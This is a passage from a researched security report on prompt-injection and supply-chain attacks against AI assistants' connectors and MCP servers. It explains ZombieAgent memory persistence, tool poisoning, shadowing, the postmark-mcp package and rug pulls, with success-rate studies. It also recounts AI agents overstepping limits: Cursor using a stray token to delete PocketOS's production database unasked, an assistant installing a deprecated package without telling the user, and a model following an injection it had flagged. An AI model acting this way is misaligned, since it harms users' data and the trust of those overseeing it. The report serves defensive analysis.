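More importantly, ZombieAgent kept the attack going after the conversation ended. ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, saves facts about the user and brings them into later chats. An instruction saved to memory comes back in every new conversation, even if the user has deleted the file it came from.

OpenAI had foreseen part of this danger. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could no longer use memory in that chat, so it couldn't save a malicious email's instructions for later. It also refused to open an attacker's addresses stored in memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector.

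The attacker therefore began with a file instead of an email. When the victim shared it with ChatGPT, hidden instructions in the file led ChatGPT to save two rules to its memory. The first was to look for a particular email from the attacker whenever the victim sent a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the victim mentioned. The addresses for sending data out stayed in the email, where OpenAI's restriction on memory didn't apply. The attacker could also change the instructions by sending a new email, without altering ChatGPT's memory again.

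From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each of the user's questions. The user had approved a connection to Gmail and shared one file, perhaps weeks earlier, and saw normal answers. They could have found the two rules in their saved memories, but would have needed a reason to look. Asking the user before saving a memory based on a file would have exposed the attack at the start by showing them both rules.

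Radware also showed that an attacker could do harm without stealing anything. Radware altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. In another variant, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and leaked them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same malicious email to each address.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent an improved version of the attack, which it said worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware (2026) announced the attack on 8 January. The announcement claims that attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spots in such assistants, but it gives no example, and Radware sells protection against such attacks. Its technical report is better evidence, since OpenAI's bug bounty contractor reproduced the attack. SecurityWeek's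 *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* confirms the date of the fix but, like Radware, doesn't say what OpenAI changed. The public-address rule now restricts how data can leave. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI also closed the gap between memory and connectors, so it is safer for a user who has shared a suspicious file to check their saved memories as well as delete the file.

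### A newer way out of Gmail

Researchers have continued to find routes that don't involve web addresses. In September 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed one that ran through OpenAI's own systems. ChatGPT runs code for a user in a container, a closed-off workspace with no direct access to the internet. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that all the containers fetched software from one internal service and could attach notes to the items stored there. One account's container could read notes left by another account's container.

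Check Point used those notes to pass messages between an attacker and the victim's ChatGPT. The victim first had to use a prompt, a shared conversation or a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had prepared. ChatGPT then fetched the attacker's instructions from the internal service, read the victim's connected Gmail and left the results for the attacker to collect, while also answering the victim's own question.

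Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that the victim got one sign of this, a small label reading "Talked to Gmail". It appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late to prevent anything, but it could have alerted a user whose question had nothing to do with email. OpenAI shut down the internal service that provided this way out, so the attack no longer works.

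## MCP servers that mislead the assistant

In the attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, the attacker hid instructions in something the assistant read for its user, such as a document or an invitation. Someone who runs an MCP server can instruct the assistant more directly, by putting instructions in the server's tool descriptions, which the assistant reads, often before the user has asked for anything.

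### Instructions in a tool description

The model receives the full description of every tool, while the user usually sees only a name or a short summary. A server's author can therefore use a tool's description to give the model instructions that the user never reads. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer named this attack tool poisoning in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025).

The attack was tested on Cursor, an assistant for programmers. A malicious MCP server offered a tool that added two numbers but also took a third input, a text field with no obvious purpose. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to copy two private files into that field and not to mention it. One file held the settings for the user's MCP servers, which often include passwords. The other was an SSH key, which programmers use to log in to remote computers. When the user asked for a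 sum, Cursor read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers.

The malicious server supplied two of Willison's three conditions for data theft: untrusted content, in its description, and a way to send data out, through the tool call. Cursor already had the third, access to private files. The tool looked like a calculator, so someone checking their connectors for tools that can send data to strangers would probably not have suspected it.

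Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the confirmation prompt didn't show the full input, even when expanded, so the key stayed hidden. A complete prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the theft, though Invariant Labs warns that a model can encode stolen data so that it doesn't look like a key. Asking for approval before opening the files would have been safer, because adding two numbers doesn't require reading any.

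### One server's effect on another's tools

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the assistant never calls it, because its description can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

In one demonstration, researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that had a tool for adding numbers. They claimed in the adding tool's description that the email tool had to send every message to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's email to that address, although the user had named a different recipient.

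The same could happen to the lease if the user had connected both Gmail and a small, malicious server for converting units. If the user asked the assistant to email the lease to Ana, it would call Google's real "send_message" tool but enter the attacker's address as the recipient. The call would carry a valid access token, so Google's server would have no basis for rejecting it. Willison relates such attacks to the "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its permissions.

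In Invariant Labs' test, the wrong address appeared only in the inputs of the email call. A confirmation prompt showing the recipient would have exposed it, and most people can check an email address more easily than a long block of text. Without a prompt, the user could still find the address in their sent mail, but only after the attacker had the lease.

A malicious server has more to interfere with when the assistant is also connected to other servers. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested assistants while controlling one of the connected servers. Attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time when that server was the only one and 78.3 percent when it was one of five.

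Maloyan and Namiot also compared ways to stop attacks that cross from one server to another. Without protection, these attacks succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced this only to 47.2 percent. When the software asked the user before data crossed, the rate fell to 31.7 percent, but the share of tasks the assistant completed also dropped, from 94.2 to 87.4 percent. Blocking all such transfers cut successful attacks to 8.7 percent, but the assistant could then complete only 61.8 percent of its tasks. The lease request would fail, because it moves a file from Drive to Gmail. Asking the user looks like the better compromise, but the 31.7 percent figure depends on people reading each prompt carefully, which Maloyan and Namiot doubt they would do.

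### An email server that copied its users' mail

Reading the tool list can reveal a poisoned description, but it would not have helped the users of postmark-mcp, an email server whose author hid the theft in its code.

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. It had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, a registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025 someone else uploaded a copy to npm under the name postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, contained one extra line that blind-copied outgoing emails to the uploader's address. Koi, the security company that first reported the theft, called it the first malicious MCP server found in the real world. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms the version number.

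The attacker released 15 working versions of the package within about two days, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). Koi stresses that these versions worked properly, and Postmark writes that the attacker used them to build trust. But users had little time to come to trust the package itself, so its resemblance to an official Postmark product probably mattered more.

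No one has published the number of actual installations. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643. These figures are compatible because the package was on npm for ten days at most. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were using it and that the package's author received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits that these are guesses, and it sells a product that blocks such packages.

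In the code that Snyk published, the server added the blind copy only after it had received the assistant's call. The "sendEmail" tool had inputs for the recipient, subject and text, which the assistant filled in correctly, but none for a blind copy. The server's success message named the intended recipient, so nothing looked wrong to the assistant. The email arrived as usual, and its recipient couldn't see the blind copy.

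A confirmation prompt that showed every input in full would therefore have looked right to a careful user. A model better at resisting injected instructions would not have helped either, because the extra address never reached the model. Snyk advised companies to block the author's domain on their networks, but the server passed the address to Postmark, which delivered the copy from its own systems. A company's network would have carried only normal traffic to Postmark. The copies did leave a trace in the email logs, where Koi and Snyk told users to look for the address.

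To prevent the theft, users had to check who had published the package before installing it. But Maloyan and Namiot found that 73 percent of 127 installation guides told readers to run code straight from GitHub without verifying it. A service's own remote server, such as Google's for Gmail, avoids this particular risk because no outside developer's code handles the mail.

The author deleted postmark-mcp from npm after Koi asked about it. This stopped new downloads, but existing installations kept copying users' mail. Users had to uninstall the package themselves and replace any passwords they had sent through it.

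### How often assistants follow poisoned descriptions

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on each of seven programs, most of them coding assistants, that connect to MCP servers (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). One was a version of Invariant Labs' calculator attack. The other three were meant to make the program log the user's activity, show a link with a hidden destination, or download and run a script.

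| Program | Attacks prevented | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of program matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't establish this, because the programs didn't all run the same model. Cursor, which did worst, used several models under its default setting, while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Huang and colleagues credit the model for the refusals by Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to read the private files. They also don't report how many times they repeated each attack.

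Their observations about the programs themselves are more useful. Five of the seven accepted tool descriptions without checking them for suspicious content, and the other two made only limited checks. Claude Desktop and Cline included every input in their approval prompts, but users had to scroll sideways to see long inputs in full. An attacker could rely on users to press "Approve" without scrolling.

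Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, did more to separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. In July 2026 they ran 18 models through 11 frameworks, which are libraries developers use to build assistants, and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. They tested each pairing with 45 attacks, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

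In each test, the assistant had access to a malicious server and an honest one with tools for files and web requests. Shaikh and Montaruli planted a secret in a folder, gave the assistant a harmless task and recorded any request that reached the attacker's address. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant made a tool call that helped the attack, such as reading the planted file or sending something to that address.

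By that measure, 22.9 percent of the tests with a valid result were successful attacks. The researchers confirmed that the secret had reached the attacker's address in only 255 tests, or about 2.8 percent. That figure probably understates the danger. In another 1,067 tests, the assistant called a tool on the malicious server itself. The server only recorded these calls, but a real attacker would have received whatever they contained.

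The model made a large difference. Attacks succeeded 49.7 percent of the time against Amazon Nova Pro, 12.4 percent against GPT-5.5 and 0.4 percent against Claude Fable 5. The rate was 14.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind many of the good results in the seven-program test. A model with that failure rate would have a better than even chance of resisting all of four independent attacks, so resisting four attacks is weak evidence that a program is safe.

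In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the instruction was a prompt injection and then followed it anyway. A user who saw such a warning might wrongly assume that the assistant had refused the instruction.

None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. In nine of the twelve set-ups, attacks succeeded at similar rates, between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. The rate was 16.6 percent for Pydantic AI because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool. The rate for AG2 was 4.6 percent, mainly because it rarely completed the outgoing request.

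Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance came from the models. This is broadly right for the averages, but the framework could still matter for a particular model, since the success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups.

The tests ran automatically and covered only single requests, so they don't show how often a user who reads confirmation prompts would have stopped an attack. The attacks built on published techniques, which some models may have learned to resist in training. Those models could do worse against new techniques.

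### Whether MCP makes attacks easier

Poisoned descriptions could be a problem for any assistant with tools. Maloyan and Namiot argue that MCP itself increases the risk, with attacks succeeding 23 to 41 percent more often than in equivalent systems without it. They used 847 attack scenarios, 710 of them adapted from two existing collections and 137 written for MCP.

The baseline used the same tools, but the software called them directly as functions instead of through MCP servers. The injected text and the model's instructions stayed the same, and the network delays were matched. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

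| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success through MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attacks from one server on another's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The advertised range of 23 to 41 percent should be in percentage points, and it leaves out the smallest difference, 16.6 points. In relative terms, the increases run from 53 to 211 percent, and the overall success rate doubled. Elsewhere in the paper, Maloyan and Namiot give a much smaller increase of 7 to 15 points, based on a comparison with earlier benchmark results.

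It is also unclear why models would be so much more likely to obey the same text when it came through MCP. The paper attributes this to the lack of barriers between MCP servers, but a model that calls functions directly also reads all the results together, and the paper identifies no other cause. Its case is stronger for sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the assistant's model. Attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2 percent of the time, and the direct-call system had no equivalent feature.

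*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) reports the opposite overall result, with attacks succeeding 73.5 percent of the time against direct function calls and 62.59 percent against MCP. But attacks aimed specifically at the model succeeded more often against MCP, at 68.28 percent compared with 59 percent for direct function calls. The two studies used different attacks and systems, so we can't tell from them how much risk MCP adds. The 23 to 41 percent figure also comes from three models released in 2024, which makes it a poor guide to assistants in late 2026. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, which used different attacks, the three most resistant Claude models had rates below 2 percent.

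MCP makes it easy to add a stranger's tools to an assistant that already has access to private data. Comparing the same tools with and without MCP doesn't measure that risk, because the researchers have already chosen the tools.

### Ordinary flaws in honest servers

An honest server can also be dangerous because of an ordinary programming mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, describes one that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported to five organisations, including Google, JPMorgan Chase and the French government's digital directorate. Their servers accepted a web address or part of one from an assistant and sent a request without properly checking where it would lead. Someone who had hijacked the assistant could use such a server to reach internal systems that they couldn't contact directly. The flaw is called server-side request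 forgery and is much older than MCP. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, and only one checked the address against an approved list. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates Google's flaw as high severity, at 8.0 out of 10. Google fixed it with lists of allowed and blocked network addresses, among other checks. Mohiuddin says that all five organisations have fixed their servers, but that five US federal servers still have open problems. A confirmation prompt is a weak defence because a harmless-looking address can redirect the server somewhere else, so the server has to check the final destination itself.

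### Who should check the servers

Several researchers blame the protocol's design. Yang, Wu and Chen tested 17 kinds of attack for *MCPSecBench* (2025), and those aimed at the protocol succeeded every time on all three platforms. They conclude that the specification lacks built-in defences. The draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026) also states that the specification "does not define normative security requirements". MCP's authorisation rules control who may use a server, but they don't make the server's descriptions trustworthy.

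Shaikh and Montaruli found that the software's maintainers disagree about who should do the checking. The pair sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. Responding to a report about descriptions that change, the maintainers of MCP's software kit wrote that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls", meaning that the assistant has to check what it is about to do. LangChain, which makes the most widely downloaded of the frameworks tested, replied that its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, treat a connected MCP server as one the user has already decided to trust.

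The maintainers are right that a malicious server can't be relied on to report its own behaviour. A ban on instructions in descriptions would also be hard to enforce, because legitimate descriptions contain them too. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for suspicious wording, which caught only 20 of their 45 attacks. It also flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions, 6 of them because they included an instruction to use a related tool instead.

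But reviewing tool calls works only if the assistant shows the user enough to judge them, and Cursor's prompt hid the stolen key. Microsoft's position makes sense for a company that runs its own servers, but less so for someone who finds a server in a public registry and has no practical way to inspect its code.

The assistant's maker is in the best position to prevent tool poisoning, because its software receives every tool description and every proposed call. It can show inputs in full, reject duplicate tool names and ask before data moves from one server to another. MCP's maintainers could help by making some of these protections mandatory, so that users don't have to check which assistants have them. These protections would not have caught postmark-mcp, because its descriptions and calls were harmless. To catch a server like that, the registry or directory offering it has to verify who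 published it and check the code behind its tools.

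## Connectors that change after the user approves them

A user who checks a connector before approving it sees only the current version. The publisher can later add tools or rewrite the descriptions of existing ones, and the approval usually stays in force. For example, someone might connect their cloud drive so that an assistant can find a lease, and a month later the same connection might also let the assistant delete that file.

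### Six weeks of changes

PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, tracked the connectors for ChatGPT and Claude from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, the company reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37 percent, changed in that time. Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. Another 12 tools went from read-only to write-capable.

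Google Drive's connector grew from 35 tools to 47, and the number marked destructive rose from 9 to 16. The new tools let an assistant delete, share, upload and overwrite files. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* tells developers to mark a tool as destructive if it can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Someone who connected Drive in May to ask about a lease could have had seven more destructive tools available by July, though the question required none of them.

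Dropbox changed more, growing from 8 tools, 3 of which could write, to 24, of which 10 could write and 4 were destructive. General instructions for the model also appeared in its connector and 282 others. An MCP server sends these when the assistant connects, in addition to its tool descriptions. ChatGPT began reading them only in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, so the rise from zero to 283 largely reflects a new feature in ChatGPT. Some servers may have been sending the same text for months before that.

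PromptArmor acknowledges that most of these instructions help the assistant use the connector well. Its example of a riskier instruction, from a connector called Aleph, is to call a feedback tool whenever another tool returns wrong or incomplete results. The feedback could include the private data the user was working with.

PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the subject, doesn't report that any of these changes hurt anyone. One change every nine minutes across 2,517 connectors averages fewer than three changes per connector in six weeks. A few connectors account for a large share of the changes. Zscaler, a security service, added 122 tools in a single day. Some of the 12 tools whose labels changed to write-capable may have been able to write all along, since developers label their own tools and OpenAI rejects submissions with labels that don't match what the tool does.

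The 37 percent figure may still be too low for connectors that people had already approved when the survey began. The two directories grew from 1,442 connectors in early May to 2,468 at the end of June, so many of the 2,517 must have joined partway through and had less time to change.

### When the user sees a new consent screen

Google's consent screen lists OAuth scopes, not the assistant's tools. The user's approval therefore covers anything those scopes permit, including actions by tools added later. Suppose an assistant has the full `drive` scope but only has tools for searching and reading. If its maker adds a tool for deleting files, the existing access token already permits deletion, so Google has no reason to ask the user again. If the assistant had only the `drive.readonly` scope, the new tool wouldn't work until the user approved a broader one.

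| Change | Number in PromptArmor's survey | Would the service ask the user again? |
|---|---|---|
| New OAuth scope | 86 | Usually, because the old token doesn't include it |
| New tool | 1,686 | Only if it needs a scope the user hasn't granted |
| Rewritten tool description | 1,127 | No |
| Different tool inputs | 664 | No |
| New general instructions | 283 | No |
| Different server address | 50 | Only if the new address needs its own sign-in |

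Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, Dropbox's from 0 to 8, and the one for Brex, a finance service, added 16. If the 86 new scopes include all of these, the three connectors account for two-thirds of them, and very few of the other connectors that changed could have triggered a consent screen by requesting a new scope.

Dropbox's starting figure of zero is odd, because the connector already had three tools that could write and must have had permission to use them. PromptArmor may have counted only the scopes that a connector declared publicly, in which case Dropbox users may not have seen eight new requests. In a company, the request may also go to an administrator instead of the user. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* notes that an administrator may have to reauthorise Google Drive's scopes before employees can use its newer actions.

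Organisations that review connectors can miss these changes too. Dartmouth, an American college, reviews a Claude connector once and then lets other people install it without another review unless its scope changes. If the college means OAuth scopes, a connector could gain a tool for deleting files without triggering a second review. The assistant may still ask for confirmation before using the new tool, depending on the user's settings.

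### Who reviews the changes

The assistant's maker can check a change even when the service doesn't ask the user about it. OpenAI used to review each change before release. In *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted the company's rule that published tool names and descriptions were "locked for safety" until the developer resubmitted the app. The rule still applied in August 2026, when jbrodriguez asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a small edit to a description wasn't showing up in ChatGPT. OpenAI had therefore probably reviewed and approved many of the ChatGPT changes in PromptArmor's survey, though users had not.

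These reviews were slow. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer describes waiting almost two months to release a fix for a small interface bug, which didn't affect any tool definitions, while users put up with it. An OpenAI employee later replied that publication had become much faster.

By November 2026, OpenAI had moved to automated checks. It periodically fetches each server's list of tools and compares it with the published one. A new tool becomes available once it passes the checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. A developer who wants to move the server to a different host has to submit a new plugin. But OpenAI keeps only the definitions, and ChatGPT's calls go to the developer's live server. If the developer changes what a tool such as "search" does without changing its description, users get the new behaviour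 immediately.

Anthropic lets developers change a listed server's tools without resubmitting it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected. Anthropic does promise "initial and ongoing reviews" in its directory policy, so it may still examine a changed connector, but the developer doesn't have to wait for that review. In the initial review, Anthropic by default scans a new server automatically and lists it. Its reviewers test each tool only for the connectors it selects for closer review.

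Microsoft has loosened its rules for Copilot connectors. It previously told developers who wanted to submit a connector that it enabled only tools that search and fetch. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports that since late November, connectors to outside services can also create, change and delete content if the publisher offers tools for it. Microsoft has also been introducing automatic tool updates. Its *Dynamic Tool Discovery for Declarative Agents and Federated Copilot Connectors* presents immediate access to new features as the benefit. A Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors* adds that Microsoft screens new and modified tools and blocks those that fail.

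### Deliberate bait-and-switch

A dishonest publisher can exploit all this by offering a useful server, waiting for people to trust it, and then changing what it does. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, calls this a rug pull. The publisher can swap in a malicious tool description, add a backdoor to the code or redirect the connection to another server. *ChainWatch* (2026), a proposal for detecting multi-step attacks, notes that MCP gives the assistant no built-in way to detect when a server changes its tools after approval. The publisher of postmark-mcp carried out much the same kind of attack.

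Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for signs of such switches in the public MCP registry, where anyone can list a server. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or address between versions. The most suspicious group was 370 servers that had kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine. But an assistant that already uses the server is not notified, and neither the assistant nor the registry can distinguish a new hosting provider from a takeover.

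Kraishan also found that 40.6 percent of the servers had changed "silently", but that figure includes any rewording of the server's description. At least half of the servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they appeared. Many of their authors were probably correcting a new listing.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan couldn't see whether anyone had swapped a harmless definition for a malicious one. A separate scan of code from 14,353 servers found no obvious hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones. Such swaps are possible, but there is little sign so far that they are common.

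### New code under a fixed version number

People who run an MCP server on their own computer can stay on one version, which is called pinning. This should protect them from a rug pull in a later version. But most programs rely on packages written by other people, called dependencies, and these can change even if the server's version doesn't.

In November 2026 the security company Corelight described an MCP server in its lab that was pinned to one version but had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, 23 of the server's 69 packages changed, including one for encryption and MCP's software kit. The program that launched the server had installed the right version of it but ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version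 of every dependency. The program rebuilt the installation about every two days, each time downloading whatever dependency versions were then current.

Users could not have seen this in the assistant, because the tools and their descriptions could stay the same. The servers on that computer could reach 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, and any code in their dependencies had the same access. Help Net Security doesn't report that any of the 15 sets contained malicious code. But the malicious version of a hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, and a computer that keeps downloading new packages has more chances to install it.

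Corelight then examined 35 servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or whenever someone installed or rebuilt the server. The sample is too small and selective to estimate a rate for all MCP servers, but it shows that the problem wasn't limited to one server.

### Abandoned servers that assistants remember

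A server that never changes can also become unsafe, because people keep finding flaws in it after its developers have stopped fixing them. Glow Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that coding assistants were installing such servers for their users. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes one case in which an assistant had to set up a server for GitHub. GitHub maintains its own, but the assistant chose an old example server from Anthropic that had appeared in its training data. The archived code for that server carries a notice that it will receive no more security updates.

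The researchers found the same behaviour in several assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. In 98 percent of the sessions, the name of the abandoned server appeared to come from the model's memory, and in the rest the user had asked for it. They looked only at sessions in which an assistant installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often assistants do this.

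Four of the flaws in these old servers are high severity. The worst is in a server that lets an assistant control a web browser. An injected instruction can make it start any other program on the computer, although the user agreed only to web browsing. Glow Labs hadn't seen anyone exploit this, but the maintainers won't fix it.

Looking up a package before installing it should help, but it didn't in one session where the user asked for a server and left the choice to the assistant. The assistant looked up a package, received the message "This package is deprecated", installed it anyway and never told the user. A confirmation prompt showing the package's name, publisher and deprecation notice would have let the user choose another. The assistant's software could fetch that notice itself, so the user would see it even if the model didn't mention it.

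### A second AI service behind the connector

The company behind a connector can also change where the connector sends the user's data. According to PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to pass some requests to another AI service. PromptArmor assessed each tool but doesn't report tracing any data, so the number is an estimate. It flagged 386 of 7,517 tools, about 5 percent, which means many of the 189 connectors also have tools that don't seem to involve a second AI.

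If a Claude user asks about a past meeting, for example, Claude may call Zoom's search tool. Zoom may send the query to any of twelve outside companies and use one of ten families of AI models to answer it. Zoom already has the recordings, but the query may include something Claude just read in an email. Zoom or its suppliers could switch models without changing the tool, so neither the user nor Anthropic would see a difference in the connector. Only the company that runs the connector can reliably disclose such a change. A user who wants to know where a query may end up has to read that company's privacy terms as well as Anthropic's.

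### The cost of each remedy

Kraishan proposes that assistants ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host, and that the registry publish the differences between versions so that assistants can warn users. Microsoft already does something similar for individual tools. According to Xcelcor, if a Copilot user has chosen "Always allow" for a tool, that permission lapses when the publisher changes the tool.

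Asking users about every change would be tiresome. PromptArmor itemised about 3,900 changes, so a user with ten typical connectors would have faced about 16 questions in six weeks, many of them about a reworded description. If assistants asked only when a read-only connector or tool became able to write, the same user would see about one question a year. However, that rule would have missed Drive's new tools for deleting files, because Drive could already write. Assistants could cover those by also asking about every new destructive tool. PromptArmor counted 196 of these added to ChatGPT's existing connectors, so someone with ten connectors would get roughly one extra question every six weeks, which most people could tolerate.

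These questions would depend on publishers labelling their tools honestly, since the assistant can't verify a label. They would help when a company adds features openly, but a thief would leave the old label in place.

Disabling new actions by default avoids the extra questions. Administrators of ChatGPT company workspaces can do this for many apps, but someone then has to review each new action while colleagues wait for it. The setting also applies only to actions added later, so it wouldn't necessarily stop an existing tool that gains the ability to write.

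Freezing the code works for servers on the user's own computer. Corelight froze five of them by installing every dependency once from a lock file and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages always matched the original list. But when Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day, including some that were important for security. Frozen code needs someone to update it, or it ends up like the abandoned servers that Glow Labs found. James Lagermann, who led the work at Corelight, runs a nightly check for known flaws on the servers he maintains and updates them the next morning.

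Few people will do that at home. For services such as Gmail or Drive, they are usually better off with the service's own remote server, because the company installs the security fixes. But they can't freeze that server or see its code, so they also have to accept the company's other changes.

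## Code changes and deletions nobody approved

A connector gives an assistant a fixed list of tools, but coding assistants such as Cursor can also run commands on the programmer's computer. A command can usually open any file the programmer can. If one of those files holds a key to another service, the assistant can use that service too, even if nobody connected the assistant to it. In April 2026 Cursor used such a key to delete a company's live database, with no attacker involved. Researchers had shown the previous summer that a stranger could make Cursor run a program by posting a Slack message.

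### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a software hosting company. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that Cursor ran into a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage space on Railway that holds a database. It looked for an API token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database that customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Crane could see.

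| Date in April 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 | Cursor deletes the volume in the afternoon. Within ten minutes, Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. |
| Saturday 25 | People arrive to collect rental cars, and the rental companies can't find their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane publishes his account. PocketOS is by then running on a three-month-old backup. |
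| Sunday 26 | Cooper and Crane make contact, and Railway restores the data within 30 minutes. |
| Tuesday 28 | Railway publishes its own account and explains what it has changed. |

Published accounts differ on the date, the length of the outage and the amount of data lost. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also date it to Friday 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that date was a Saturday.

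The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage. That figure comes from Crane's post, where it is the time that had passed when he wrote the post. The rental companies could already use PocketOS again by then, but without the last three months of records. The missing data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Monday, probably because of a difference in time zones.

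Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Railway later recovered the database, and both companies confirmed the recovery, but the OECD's summary still lists "significant data loss" without mentioning it. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) describes the source of the recovered data as "a more recent backup", so the last entries before the deletion might have been missing, though nobody has reported this.

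Any lasting loss was therefore small, but Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway's 30-minute figure leaves out most of the delay, because it starts when Cooper and Crane made contact. On Saturday night, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

### The decision to delete

Nobody had asked Cursor to delete anything. Two causes on Anthropic's list fit what it did. It was overeager when it used a token it happened to find, and it apparently made an honest mistake when it treated a live volume as a test one. It could have reported the login problem and asked for the right details.

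PocketOS had given Cursor written safety rules, and Cursor's maker had added its own. One rule, which the assistant quoted afterwards, forbade destructive commands in git, the program most programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so read literally, the rule didn't cover it. A broader rule might have helped, but it would still have been only text given to the model, and nothing would have stopped a command that broke it. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the services to enforce the limits.

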